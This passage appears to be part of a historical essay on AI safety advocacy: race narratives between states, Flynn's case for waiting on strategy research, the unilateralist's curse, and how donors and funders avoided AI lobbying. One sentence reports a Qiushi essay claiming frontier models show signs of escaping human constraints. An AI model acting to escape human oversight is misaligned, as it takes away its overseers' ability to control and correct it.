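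Grace noticed that people often said America couldn't regulate AI because China would press ahead, an argument that leaves out diplomacy. If it were true, China would be well placed to propose that both slow down, since America would agree. She also noted that rivals don't always race to develop a technology that could give them an advantage. Genetic enhancement of humans might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues it, despite having no explicit agreement against it. China even imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

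### Races that one side imagined

In the middle range of Grace's game, what you do depends on what you believe about your rival, so a false belief that the rival is building can start a real race. Haydn Belfield argued in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that this has happened at least twice, and that clever and well-meaning people were responsible.

Belfield's first case is again the atomic bomb. The scientists on the Manhattan Project believed they were racing Hitler, but in June 1942 the Nazi leadership decided against an all-out effort, because it would take too long to affect the war and needed materials and workers that the armaments industry wanted. By late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat had learned from a British colleague that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist to resign over it, and officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling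 the others why.

The second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most of America's bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked seventy hours a week on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a military think tank. In 1961 a new secret estimate put the Soviet total at four, when America had about forty. Belfield thinks the false alarm may have brought forward the stockpiling of long-range missiles by about five years.

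Belfield was writing for effective altruists and thought they would recognise themselves in RAND. Ellsberg and a colleague there turned down a generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to collect, and Belfield had heard people who worried about AI say the same. Belfield feared that such people would one day become convinced of an "AGI gap", most likely with China, and push for an American crash programme costing perhaps $84 billion a year. He advised them to check that the rival is really racing and to be suspicious when officials demand secrecy, and he advised scientists to remember that such a programme can't succeed without them.

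Commenters made two good objections. One was that Belfield was judging with hindsight, because a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that building one was reasonable given what people knew in 1939. Belfield largely agreed, but replied that better information would still have helped and that the programmes carried on after it arrived. The other was that Belfield had concentrated on cases that fit the argument. The Soviet atomic bomb didn't fit, since American experts expected it to take about ten years and it took four. Belfield accepted that two stories don't establish how often people overestimate a rival, and had meant them as a caution. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a related article by Belfield and a co-author, made the more modest claim that fears of a rival's weapons can be overblown and that governments should examine them calmly.

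Belfield wants governments to know more about their rivals, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found in their model that such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because information in the model is harmful when it reveals a close contest. A leader who learns that the nearest rival is far behind can choose complete safety. The United States had such a lead in 1961, with ten times as many missiles as the Soviet Union. The model also leaves out teams that are wrong about their rivals, and such mistakes were the whole problem in Belfield's cases.

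Belfield's work therefore gives limited support to people who opposed talking to governments. Belfield worried about experts telling officials that a rival is ahead, which is quite different from telling them that the technology might kill everyone. In both of the historical cases, more honest conversation with officials might have helped.

### What alerted governments to AI

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The board game has great prestige in China, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". That October the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which discussed fears of superintelligent AI and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy. So two years after Bostrom's book, American officials had heard the warning,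 and they neither panicked nor tried to build superintelligent AI.

China's State Council issued a national plan in July 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its stated reasons were economic growth, national security and the fact that other major countries were already making AI a priority. It also called for safety assessments and ethical rules. The plan is dated a week before Musk told American governors that AI threatened civilisation, so his speech can't have prompted it. AlphaGo and the American government's own AI strategy are more plausible influences.

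In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, a remark that soon became a standard quotation. SwissCognitive's *Philanthropists should treat AI as an ethical not a technological challenge* (2019) used it to suggest that an "AI arms race" would continue even though Google had given up much of its Pentagon work after a staff revolt. Congress had meanwhile created a commission on AI and national security, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the commission urged the government to compete much harder with China, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

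All of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Governments already cared about AI as a source of military and economic power, but they mostly lacked any serious interest in AGI.

After ChatGPT's release, public warnings that AI could cause human extinction followed in 2023. If such warnings were going to start a race between states, it should have begun then, but the first official response was milder. Britain held a summit on AI safety that November, where China and the United States signed the same declaration about the risks, and both Britain and the United States announced safety institutes. For about a year, the governments that heard the loudest warnings seem to have recognized AI's danger as well as its power.

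The race argument became much more prominent in 2024. In June Aschenbrenner, who no longer worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that the American government would end up running an AGI project and arguing that the free world had to beat China. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its first recommendation. The next day the journalist Garrison Lovely replied in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing towards AGI. Belfield had predicted something close to this two years earlier, and Aschenbrenner had come from the effective altruism movement.

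President Trump made winning the race official policy. In January 2025 he revoked Biden's main order on AI and signed his own, with the declared aim of American "dominance". That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones, and Trump called it a wake-up call. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The government's AI plan, published in July, was titled *Winning the Race*. In November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research in government laboratories, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's.

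The comparison overstates the Genesis Mission, which is not a state project to build AGI. Private companies still develop the leading American models. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell some of its powerful chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. A government would be very unlikely to do that if it believed AGI would decide who rules the world.

China's position has also become harder to describe as a simple race. Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, has since published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The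 essay is evidence that officials can recognize the danger even in the country that Americans most often named as the reason not to slow down. It isn't a policy, though, and a government can publish such an essay while funding its own laboratories or hoping to slow down a rival.

### Whether silence could have prevented it

Governments did become interested in AI, and American leaders started talking about a race and treating safety as a distraction. People who feared this deserve some credit for foreseeing it, but they were less successful at predicting what would cause it.

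Commercial success best explains when governments became interested in AI. AlphaGo came before China's plan, and ChatGPT came before the sudden interest in AGI. DeepSeek then gave Washington a visible Chinese competitor. Like the British results in 1941, these were demonstrations that ministers could understand without having read any philosophy. Millions of people were using ChatGPT within weeks, so the safety community in Oxford and Berkeley could not have hidden it by staying quiet.

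Lobbying by companies and people close to them probably had more influence on government decisions about AI. Schmidt's commission had framed AI as a contest with China before most politicians had heard of language models. In March 2025 OpenAI cited that contest when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. A company that wants fewer rules and more electricity has an obvious reason to say the country is in a race, whether or not it believes it. Rivalry between America and China was already getting worse for reasons unrelated to AI, which must have made officials more receptive to such claims.

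The case against the safety community's warnings is stronger when it includes their effect on companies. Legg's belief in AI risk helped lead to DeepMind, and fear of what Google might do with DeepMind helped lead to OpenAI. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find money. Altman may have been teasing, but his claim about people's interest is hard to dismiss. If it is even partly right, drawing attention to AI was a real hazard. The people who took more notice of AI's power than of its danger were entrepreneurs, and their products then got the attention of governments.

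Staying away from politicians did nothing to prevent this. To avoid it, the community would have had to give up publishing *Superintelligence*, running LessWrong and holding conferences where founders met investors. Almost nobody proposed that, and it would have left the world with very few people working on alignment.

Silence towards governments may still have delayed a race. If the community had spent 2016 to 2022 telling generals that AGI would be the decisive technology of the century, an American or Chinese project might have started earlier. This is hard to rule out, but the White House's calm reaction in 2016 and Roosevelt's feeble committee both suggest that officials do little about a powerful technology until somebody shows them that it works, so any delay was probably short.

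After ChatGPT, staying quiet no longer had even this benefit, because officials were going to hear about AGI's power from the companies selling it. The only open question was whether anyone would tell them about the danger. Some advocates tried to do so gently, without mentioning extinction. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this cautious approach doesn't seem to have achieved anything that would prevent superintelligence.

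Grace's game gives another reason to speak openly. If governments think the chance of disaster is in the middle range, each will hold back only if it expects the other to, so each needs to know that the other is afraid. Officials in Washington can learn about Beijing's fears from an essay in Qiushi, if they read it and believe it.

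## The case for waiting until AI strategy was better understood

Even someone who trusted governments and didn't expect a warning to start a race could have declined to lobby because they didn't know what to ask for. The problem was partly technical, since nobody could say which AI systems were safe. But people who studied AI governance felt just as ignorant about strategy. They couldn't tell whether a national AI laboratory or stricter liability for accidents would make a catastrophe more or less likely, and it seemed sensible to find out before campaigning for either.

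Carrick Flynn gave the fullest account of this view in September 2017, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and managed its AI strategy programme, but wrote in a personal capacity. He was impressed by the effective altruists he met through the job, but had to explain why there was so little for most of them to do.

### Flynn's bottleneck

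Flynn distinguished AI strategy research, the study of how humanity can best get through the arrival of advanced AI, from policy implementation. Implementation means acting on that research through lobbying, electoral politics, publicity and work inside governments and companies. Flynn thought the research had hit a bottleneck, which left implementation "mostly stalled" as well.

The research questions were vague and tangled up with each other. They included how openly AI researchers should publish, whether one project would reach advanced AI first or several would at about the same time, and how governments could calm an arms race. Flynn used the term "disentanglement research" for work that turns such a mess into questions other people can study. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, gave the example of a disagreement about how AI would develop. Some people expected it to improve gradually,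 as industrial machinery did, while others expected a sudden jump to superhuman ability, and they struggled even to explain their expectations to each other. Researchers in 2017 lacked a good list of scenarios, which would have let them say, for example, that a policy would help in two scenarios but not in a third.

Very few people could do this kind of work. Flynn had tried and failed, and had watched cleverer people struggle. He admired Bostrom's work as he would a great novel, without understanding how anyone produced it, and his best advice to beginners was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". One reader searched the MIRI and FHI websites for the word "disentanglement", found nothing, and reasonably asked for three examples. Flynn wanted policy work to wait for research that he found hard to describe, and he couldn't say how long it would take.

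Ordinary political instincts didn't seem to help either. Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue that openness, competition law and campaigns against autonomous weapons might be bad, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be good. Nobody held these views firmly, and Flynn found them very counterintuitive, but the arguments were plausible enough to make him distrust rules of thumb that had worked in other fields.

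Flynn reported a wide consensus in the community, which he shared, against proposing concrete policies too early, with a few exceptions. He thought it was safe to recommend that governments fund safety research, commit to the principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested joint research projects between governments, based in fairly neutral countries and open to new members.

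Even this short list could be disputed. Miles Brundage, another researcher who commented on a draft, pointed out that there are many ways to try to avoid an arms race and that nobody knew which was best. A big international project might leak information or make the subject more political. Governments could instead subsidise developers who agreed to inspections, but that would also have drawbacks. Flynn's recommendations were closer to aims than to policies, so an official who accepted all of them would still not have known what to do.

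Flynn thought there might be a very narrow window in which the world would need a huge mobilisation of altruistic talent. To prepare for it, he wanted people to build up their skills, try to get into influential positions, especially in the American federal government, and stay in touch with each other so that they could act at short notice once the direction was clear.

Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, and Muehlhauser, another senior employee there, commented on Flynn's drafts. Flynn warned readers not to assume that any of his commenters agreed with him. Still, Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, clearly knew the argument, and Karnofsky had published a similar one the year before. The list of commenters also makes the "wide consensus" slightly weaker evidence, because people who read each other's drafts tend to make the same mistakes.

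The essay is now labeled "No longer endorsed", without explanation, so it isn't clear whether Flynn, who ran for Congress in 2022, came to think the advice was wrong or only out of date.

### Why an early mistake might last

Waiting makes the most sense if early mistakes are hard to correct. Flynn noted that it is difficult to pass a law that is the exact opposite of one you recently lobbied for. This is an example of lock-in, in which an early law, institution or public framing becomes hard to reverse. An agency that exists to promote AI will hire people whose careers depend on promoting it. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it keeps out competitors. And if voters first hear about AI safety as one party's cause, the other party may oppose it for years.

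Six months before Flynn's essay, *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017) applied similar reasoning to effective altruism itself. One of its examples of a choice that might be hard to reverse was making the movement's brand explicitly political. The general argument is that you should hold off on an action if you can't undo it and could still take it later. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) reported hearing this argument fairly often, and also making it, but thought it needed qualifying.

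The argument needs at least two qualifications when applied to AI policy. First, some policies are easy to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order within days of taking office, and although a statute is harder to repeal, legislators can write one that expires unless they renew it. Second, doing nothing can also cause lock-in, because an industry that grows for ten years without regulation will have more money to fight it later. Berger and Oehlsen similarly write that the growing economic importance of AI has produced a well-financed opposition to many safety efforts. Someone who wanted to keep every option open in 2017 therefore had to consider which options would disappear through inaction.

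### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave a reason to hold back from a proposal that you think is good but everybody else in the field thinks is premature. When several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, and each judges independently whether it would do good, the person who most overrates it may go ahead even if it is harmful. For example, nineteen of the twenty most advanced countries might decide against cooling the planet with sulphate particles, and the twentieth could still do it. In 1859, a landowner called Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia. Many others could have done the same but had not, and the descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

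Bostrom and colleagues put the problem into a simple model. An action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* people sees that value plus a random error. *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is less than *x*. If *V* is negative, the chance that a given person mistakes the action for a good one is 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person then has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even if none of them is selfish or reckless.

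The proposed remedy, the principle of conformity, is for people in this position to become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They can pool their evidence or hold a vote. If they can't talk to each other, they can each require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, a person should go ahead only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 when two people could act, or more than 1 when four could.

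History gives the principle only mixed support. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. They found it embarrassing that the principle could even imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. A LessWrong post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* complains that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from doing something, and recommends arguing about the specific harm instead.

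The unilateralist's curse applies to some kinds of AI advocacy much more than to others. Anyone famous enough can alarm a government about AI, as Musk tried to do in 2017, and nobody else can take the warning back. But one advocate can't pass a law alone. Legislators, companies and rival campaigners can all object first, and they will catch at least some of the bad ideas. So the curse is a decent reason to consult people before making a dramatic announcement, but only a weak reason to avoid drafting a bill.

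The model also assumes that people make independent errors. The early AI safety community was small, and its members read the same books. If they all made similar errors, one outlier was less likely to do something foolish, but the whole group was more likely to hold back when it should have acted.

Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the same curse can work in reverse, preventing good actions when any one person can block them. They illustrated this with the Norse god Baldr, who could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but stayed dead because one giantess refused. With the same numbers as before, a proposal with a true value of +1 has a 58% chance of failing if any of five people can veto it. A field with a few respected advisers and one main funder may well have lost some good proposals this way, though it's hard to know how many.

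### Sign uncertainty and the value of waiting

In 2020 Muehlhauser used a simple calculation to show how uncertainty about whether a grant will do good or harm lowers its value. A hypothetical $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth only 20 units on average, and each unit costs $50,000.

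The second grant is still worth making if there is no better use for the money. But Open Philanthropy funded only projects above a certain benefit per dollar, so halving a project's value could rule it out. Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a project would do good or harm) more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical alignment. Applying the same standard to both would therefore tend to favour technical research.

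His example leaves out what the project would be worth later, so it doesn't establish that waiting is better than acting. The following extension is not Muehlhauser's, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that waiting reveals for certain whether the project would help, do harm or achieve nothing, but that only a share *d* of the benefit remains by then. There is a 40% chance that you learn the project is good, go ahead and gain 100*d*. Otherwise you leave it alone. Waiting is therefore worth 40*d* and acting now is worth 20, so waiting is better only if *d* is more than one half.

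Small changes to the assumptions move that threshold a lot:

| Assumption | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is certain to reveal the answer | 20 | 40*d* | 0.50 |
| Waiting has a 50% chance of revealing the answer | 20 | 30*d* | 0.67 |
| You could later undo half of any harm | 30 | 40*d* | 0.75 |
| While you wait, other people do 10 units of harm that you could have prevented | 20 | 40*d* − 10 | 0.75 |
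| The chance of harm is 5% instead of 20% | 35 | 40*d* | 0.88 |

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open while you learn more "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it depends on a combination of uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to gather new information. In the example, if you could undo all the harm, acting now would be worth 40, and waiting could be better only if the opportunity grew. If waiting taught you nothing, it would be worth 20*d*, which again would be better than acting only if the opportunity grew.

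Nobody knows what *d* was for AI policy in 2017. If an opportunity loses a tenth of its value every year, less than half is left after seven years, and nearly six years passed between Flynn's essay and the burst of policy proposals in 2023. But opportunities can also grow. ChatGPT made politicians much keener to hear about AI, so some proposals were probably easier to promote in 2023 than they would have been in 2017. For those proposals, *d* may have been greater than one. This is the best argument for having waited, but it applies only to people who had the contacts and experience to use the opportunity when it came.

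### klevanoff's reply

A commenter called klevanoff agreed with most of Flynn's essay but challenged the consensus against acting early. Klevanoff argued that many problems in AI strategy would never have confident answers, so the field might keep paying for research that barely reduced its uncertainty. Meanwhile, people who cared less about rigour or human welfare would get their policies adopted. If early policies are hard to reverse, as Flynn believed, letting other people write them could be worse than writing imperfect ones.

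klevanoff also thought that influence accumulates. Whoever gives advice early builds a reputation and gets another hearing, so a group that stays silent until it is certain may find that officials have already chosen their experts. There were other advantages to starting early. Officials might first hear about AI as a question of safety and not of military advantage. Publishing a proposal would let critics improve it during the years it usually takes for research to become policy. And if some mistakes were unavoidable, it was better to make reversible ones while the stakes were low.

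Claiming an inside view of Washington, klevanoff reported that policymakers had paid little attention to AlphaGo but had certainly noticed Putin's remark earlier that month about AI and ruling the world. Think tanks were setting up AI programmes and hiring. Klevanoff predicted that AI would not stay neglected for long, and that if AI strategists did nothing, the result would be badly considered policy rather than no policy.

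This prediction held up well. Within four years Schmidt's commission had presented AI to Congress as a contest with China, close to the framing klevanoff hoped safety researchers could pre-empt. A few researchers from Oxford and Berkeley would probably not have gotten Congress's attention before Schmidt, a former head of Google, but their chances were better in 2017, when fewer people were competing for it.

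The claim about reputation is less certain, because early advice helps an adviser only if it turns out to be right. Somebody who spent 2017 telling senators that AGI was imminent might have lost credibility by 2023. klevanoff, though, wanted people to think harder about how much uncertainty they could accept, and was not calling for immediate action. Flynn and klevanoff also agreed that people with these concerns should gain influence in government. They differed over how soon those people should start making recommendations.

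Other readers doubted that the bottleneck would ever be resolved. One compared foreseeing every flaw in a policy to foreseeing every flaw in an AI's design. This reader thought it might be better to try things and learn from the results, since governments are more likely to be able to correct a bad policy than anyone is to correct a bad superintelligence.

Another reader, who knew the medical establishment well, thought ten smart effective altruists theorising about it from outside would come up with nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. The same would apply to AI strategy, which depends heavily on how governments and companies behave. This may be the most damaging objection to Flynn's plan, because it implies that the research couldn't succeed without political experience, and so it made little sense to finish it before doing any politics.

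### Whether the bottleneck cleared

Four years after Flynn's essay, the research had not produced the clear picture he was waiting for. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. They had very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, and did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. He thought they might agree less than they had a few years earlier, perhaps only because there were now more of them. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to clarify the picture through research, but he wasn't sure they had achieved much.

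Much like Flynn, he still advised people to spend years building credibility, so that they would be well placed during an "AI crunch time" when the most important decisions would be made. He guessed that if such a period came this century, it would most likely start between 2025 and 2060.

In October and November 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, surveyed people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance. It asked 229 people and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk from AI but less specific than a particular project. They also described their "theory of victory", their overall plan for how humanity could manage transformative AI. The field had many ideas but lacked confidence about what effects they would have.

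Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published in March 2023, still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck. The findings were in a separate folder with rules about sharing them, and at first readers had to request access. The findings dated quickly because OpenAI released ChatGPT just as the survey ended. A member of the team later wrote that events since then had opened "various policy windows", and that the report might now seem to have odd omissions.

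A month after the survey came out, Muehlhauser published his twelve ideas for American policy. Besides chip tracking and accident reporting, he now tentatively favoured licences for developing the most capable models, independent safety tests, and a way to shut down large computing clusters in an emergency. But he warned that any of the ideas could do more harm than good, and that to his knowledge none was detailed enough to implement immediately.

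In his post, Muehlhauser even doubted parts of Flynn's short list. He supported public money for safety research, but thought that badly targeted funding could widen the gap between what AI can do and what researchers can control. He hadn't seen a proposal for a new international institution that he expected to be both feasible and effective. Within a year, he had gone from weakly supporting subsidies for American chip factories and AI research to weakly opposing them. But he had become willing to recommend policies despite the remaining uncertainty about whether they would help or harm.

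Much of the progress seems to have come from watching the technology rather than from disentanglement. By 2023 it was clear that the most capable models came from a few companies with enormous numbers of chips, and most of Muehlhauser's ideas concerned those models or those chips. This supports waiting, because a detailed bill from 2017 could easily have regulated the wrong thing. Waiting improved the details of later bills, but the whole field didn't need to wait, because people would have learned the same facts if some of them had spent those years meeting legislators and drafting modest proposals.

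Agreement was also easier to find on narrower questions. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, May 2023) reported the views of 51 experts on 50 statements about what companies developing AGI should do. On average the experts agreed with every statement, and 98% of them supported outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. A person can support an audit without supporting a law that requires one, but this is still far more agreement than Muehlhauser had found among the veterans two years earlier.

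Berger and Oehlsen write that experts still disagree about how AI will develop and what different policies would do. Their organisation now tries several approaches and adapts as it learns, much as the reader who wanted to learn from trial and error had suggested in 2017. Similarly, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) that some preparatory action was justified despite substantial uncertainty about how dangerous faster AI progress would be. They made 23 recommendations, whereas Flynn had been comfortable with three or four, none of them detailed.

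Not everyone has become so confident. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh called near-term AI policy "confusing" apart from two priorities: helping the American government understand AGI and preparing for an agreement with China. He made specific proposals for these, including a congressional committee on AGI and a register of advanced chips. But he was unsure whether restricting chip exports to China, as the American government had been doing for about three years, would help or do harm, and opinions within AI Futures varied.

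## How the advice shaped donations and careers

The advice to donors and job-seekers mostly steered them away from advocacy. They had to decide where to give or work sooner than researchers, who could spend years working out what to ask of governments.

### A yearly guide for donors

From 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous writer called Larks published an annual comparison of AI safety charities. He had a background in institutional investment and worked much like a securities analyst, reading the year's papers and comparing each organisation's output with its budget.

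The first edition set out the case for regulation, though Larks had come to think that regulation was a mistake. The case was that somebody who develops dangerous AI puts everyone else at risk, and economists have standard remedies for such problems, including taxes and legal liability. Since the damage might be irreversible, outright regulation could seem justified too.

Larks argued that officials consult outside experts when they make policy on technical subjects, so no useful AI policy would pass unless the leading machine-learning researchers agreed on it. Pushing for policy would make agreement less likely, because researchers would see the campaigners as ignorant opponents of progress. Researchers who came to resent safety laws would also be harder to persuade to take voluntary precautions, and the laws might not work. He concluded that policy outreach to the general public was "probably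 negative in expectation", meaning that on average it would do more harm than good.

In the early editions, Larks said his account of how policy gets made applied to technical subjects, as opposed to issues on which the public has strong views. But a successful public campaign would give people strong views about AI, and officials might then act without waiting for researchers to agree. Larks would probably have disliked that, since he feared an "us-vs-them" conflict like the one over climate change. Still, his argument gives more reason to expect bad policy from a public campaign than no policy.

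The passage on politics changed little in six editions:

- The 2016 to 2018 editions named researchers at Google, Carnegie Mellon and Baidu as examples of the experts who had to agree. From 2019 Larks referred to top researchers in academia and industry.
- Every edition mentioned nuclear power as the only case he could think of in which scientists were fairly happy with punitive safety rules, and explained that many of the people who first raised concerns were scientists. In 2020 he added that the rules had basically ended progress in nuclear power, at great cost to the climate.
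- The conclusion about outreach to the public stayed the same throughout.

The added point about nuclear power doesn't quite fit the worry that safety laws might be useless, because it is another example, like the FDA's delays, of regulation holding back a technology.

By the last edition, the European Union had proposed its AI law. Larks noted that the draft exempted AGI systems that nobody used in high-risk applications. He thought the institutions it would create could in theory help to regulate AGI later, but he expected little because the EU often fails to amend its rules. He did not change his advice. That year he also described his hope that interesting research would attract more people to AI safety until enough AI researchers voluntarily chose safer techniques. He acknowledged that this plan did not work through politicians, governments or voters, and that it had weak spots, such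 as China.

### What the reviews rewarded

Larks's method of comparing charities also put advocates at a disadvantage. He mostly judged papers, partly because they are easier to measure than outreach and partly because he thought progress had to come from persuading AI researchers. An organisation that spent the year meeting legislators would have given him little to assess. In 2016 he did not look closely at the X-Risks Institute because it mainly published magazine articles. The next year he was pessimistic about a publicity effort at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk because he thought popular campaigns could harm the field's credibility.

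He was friendlier to quieter kinds of influence. He praised the Future of Life Institute for getting leading AI researchers to sign an open letter, which a White House report then cited. In 2021 he liked the policy recommendations that Toby Ord and others wrote for the British government, which he found more realistic than many earlier efforts.

Larks's own donations followed a similar pattern. He encoded his choices with a simple cipher so that readers would make up their own minds first. In 2016 he gave mainly to MIRI and FHI, with a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). In 2017 he gave significant sums to MIRI and GCRI. GCRI did some government outreach, so a little of his money probably paid for policy work, although he mainly admired how much the group published on a tiny budget. He stopped giving to MIRI after it decided in 2018 to keep most of its research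 secret, because he could no longer judge its work.

Readers could take a milder lesson from the reviews than the one Larks had written. In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Alex Flint said he basically agreed about politics, but he summarised the point as saying that direct engagement with policymakers helps while broad outreach is probably harmful "at this point". Larks had also warned against pushing directly for policy. Flint's version allows private meetings with officials and treats the objection to public outreach as temporary.

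Flint also found it distressing that after twenty years the field had no way to turn large amounts of money into progress on alignment. Larks faced a related problem in 2021, when much of the best research took place inside companies and many of the good charities already had enough money. This weakens the financial case against advocacy, because if technical groups could not use more donations, a donor could have paid for a lobbyist without taking much away from research. The donor would still have needed to believe that the lobbyist would do more good than harm, which Larks doubted.

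It is hard to say how much money the reviews moved. Giving Compass, a website for donors, recirculated Larks's 2017 edition, and he shared drafts with the organisations he reviewed, so the people running them knew his standards. But Larks thought the field's most important funder in 2017 was Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy and also ran a fund for smaller donors. Many of Larks's readers had probably already decided to fund research. Even a reader who disagreed with him about politics would have struggled to find a group that lobbied governments about AGI.

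### Where Open Philanthropy's governance money went

Open Philanthropy had enough money to create such groups. When Muehlhauser described its AI governance work in 2020, he listed the 37 grants that it had made at least partly for that purpose since 2015. Nearly half of them were from 2020. He also guessed how much of each grant supported AI governance, since some mostly paid for other things. Sorted by recipient, the list looks like this:

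| Recipient | Grants | Grants with over 90% for AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, including FHI | 11 | 7 |
| Think tanks and policy forums | 11 | 11 |
| Consultancies and one individual researcher | 3 | 3 |
| Scholarships and career advice | 4 | 1 |
| AI Impacts and OpenAI | 3 | 0 |
| Groups that also campaign | 5 | 0 |

Four of the five grants in the last row went to the Future of Life Institute, and the other went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Muehlhauser thought that less than 35% of each of those four Future of Life Institute grants supported AI governance. The first, about $1.2 million in 2015, helped pay for research grants. None of the 22 grants that were almost entirely for AI governance went to a campaigning organisation.

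The largest grants included $55 million over five years to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and £13.3 million to FHI in 2018, though much of the FHI grant paid for work on other subjects. Another $30 million went to OpenAI in a deal that gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board. Many of the other grants were for a few hundred thousand dollars or less.

Open Philanthropy's technical grants were often smaller than these. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. In 2018 it committed $1.1 million to seven doctoral students in machine learning. Larks later found that more than half of the students had published nothing relevant to AI safety in 2019 or 2020. The funder made other technical grants too, but it clearly supported work on government as well as mathematics. It spent a lot on policy expertise and little or nothing on campaigns for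 particular laws.

In a partial exception, Open Philanthropy supported both research and advocacy for goals it had come to favour, according to Muehlhauser. One goal was to improve methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems are reliable and to raise awareness of how difficult this is. He cited a report from the consultancy WestExec, whose lead author was the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy. It urged the Defense Department to change how it tests machine-learning systems. Some people would call this advocacy because it requested a particular policy, but it came from a well-connected expert and needed no public campaign.

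The list may also reflect Open Philanthropy's staffing as much as its theories. Muehlhauser explained that annual spending depended heavily on how much time staff had for AI governance and on which opportunities came up. A funder with few staff may prefer making one big grant to an established institution over founding several small campaigns. Hardly anyone was asking for money to lobby about AGI, perhaps because potential applicants knew that nobody would fund it.

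The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the same network, chose somewhat differently. In 2021 the fund, which got most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, made one of its largest grants of the year, $1.9 million, to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks. Larks estimated that about $13.8 million of the fund's $19.4 million went to work related to AI.

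### Open Philanthropy's campaigns in other causes

Open Philanthropy was much more willing to fund political work outside AI. Between 2015 and 2021 it gave more than $130 million to criminal justice reform, including to groups that campaigned to send fewer people to prison. It was the first institutional funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, and it funded California YIMBY, which lobbies the state legislature to let people build more homes. Its animal welfare grantees publicly pressured companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

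Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple who supplied the money, were even more openly political. In September 2016 they pledged $20 million of their own to help defeat Donald Trump.

So Open Philanthropy was averse specifically to advocacy about AI, and it had reasons to treat AI differently. It was unsure whether many AI policies would help or harm, whereas someone who thinks America imprisons too many people knows roughly which laws to support. Prison reform and animal welfare also had experienced organisations ready to use a grant.

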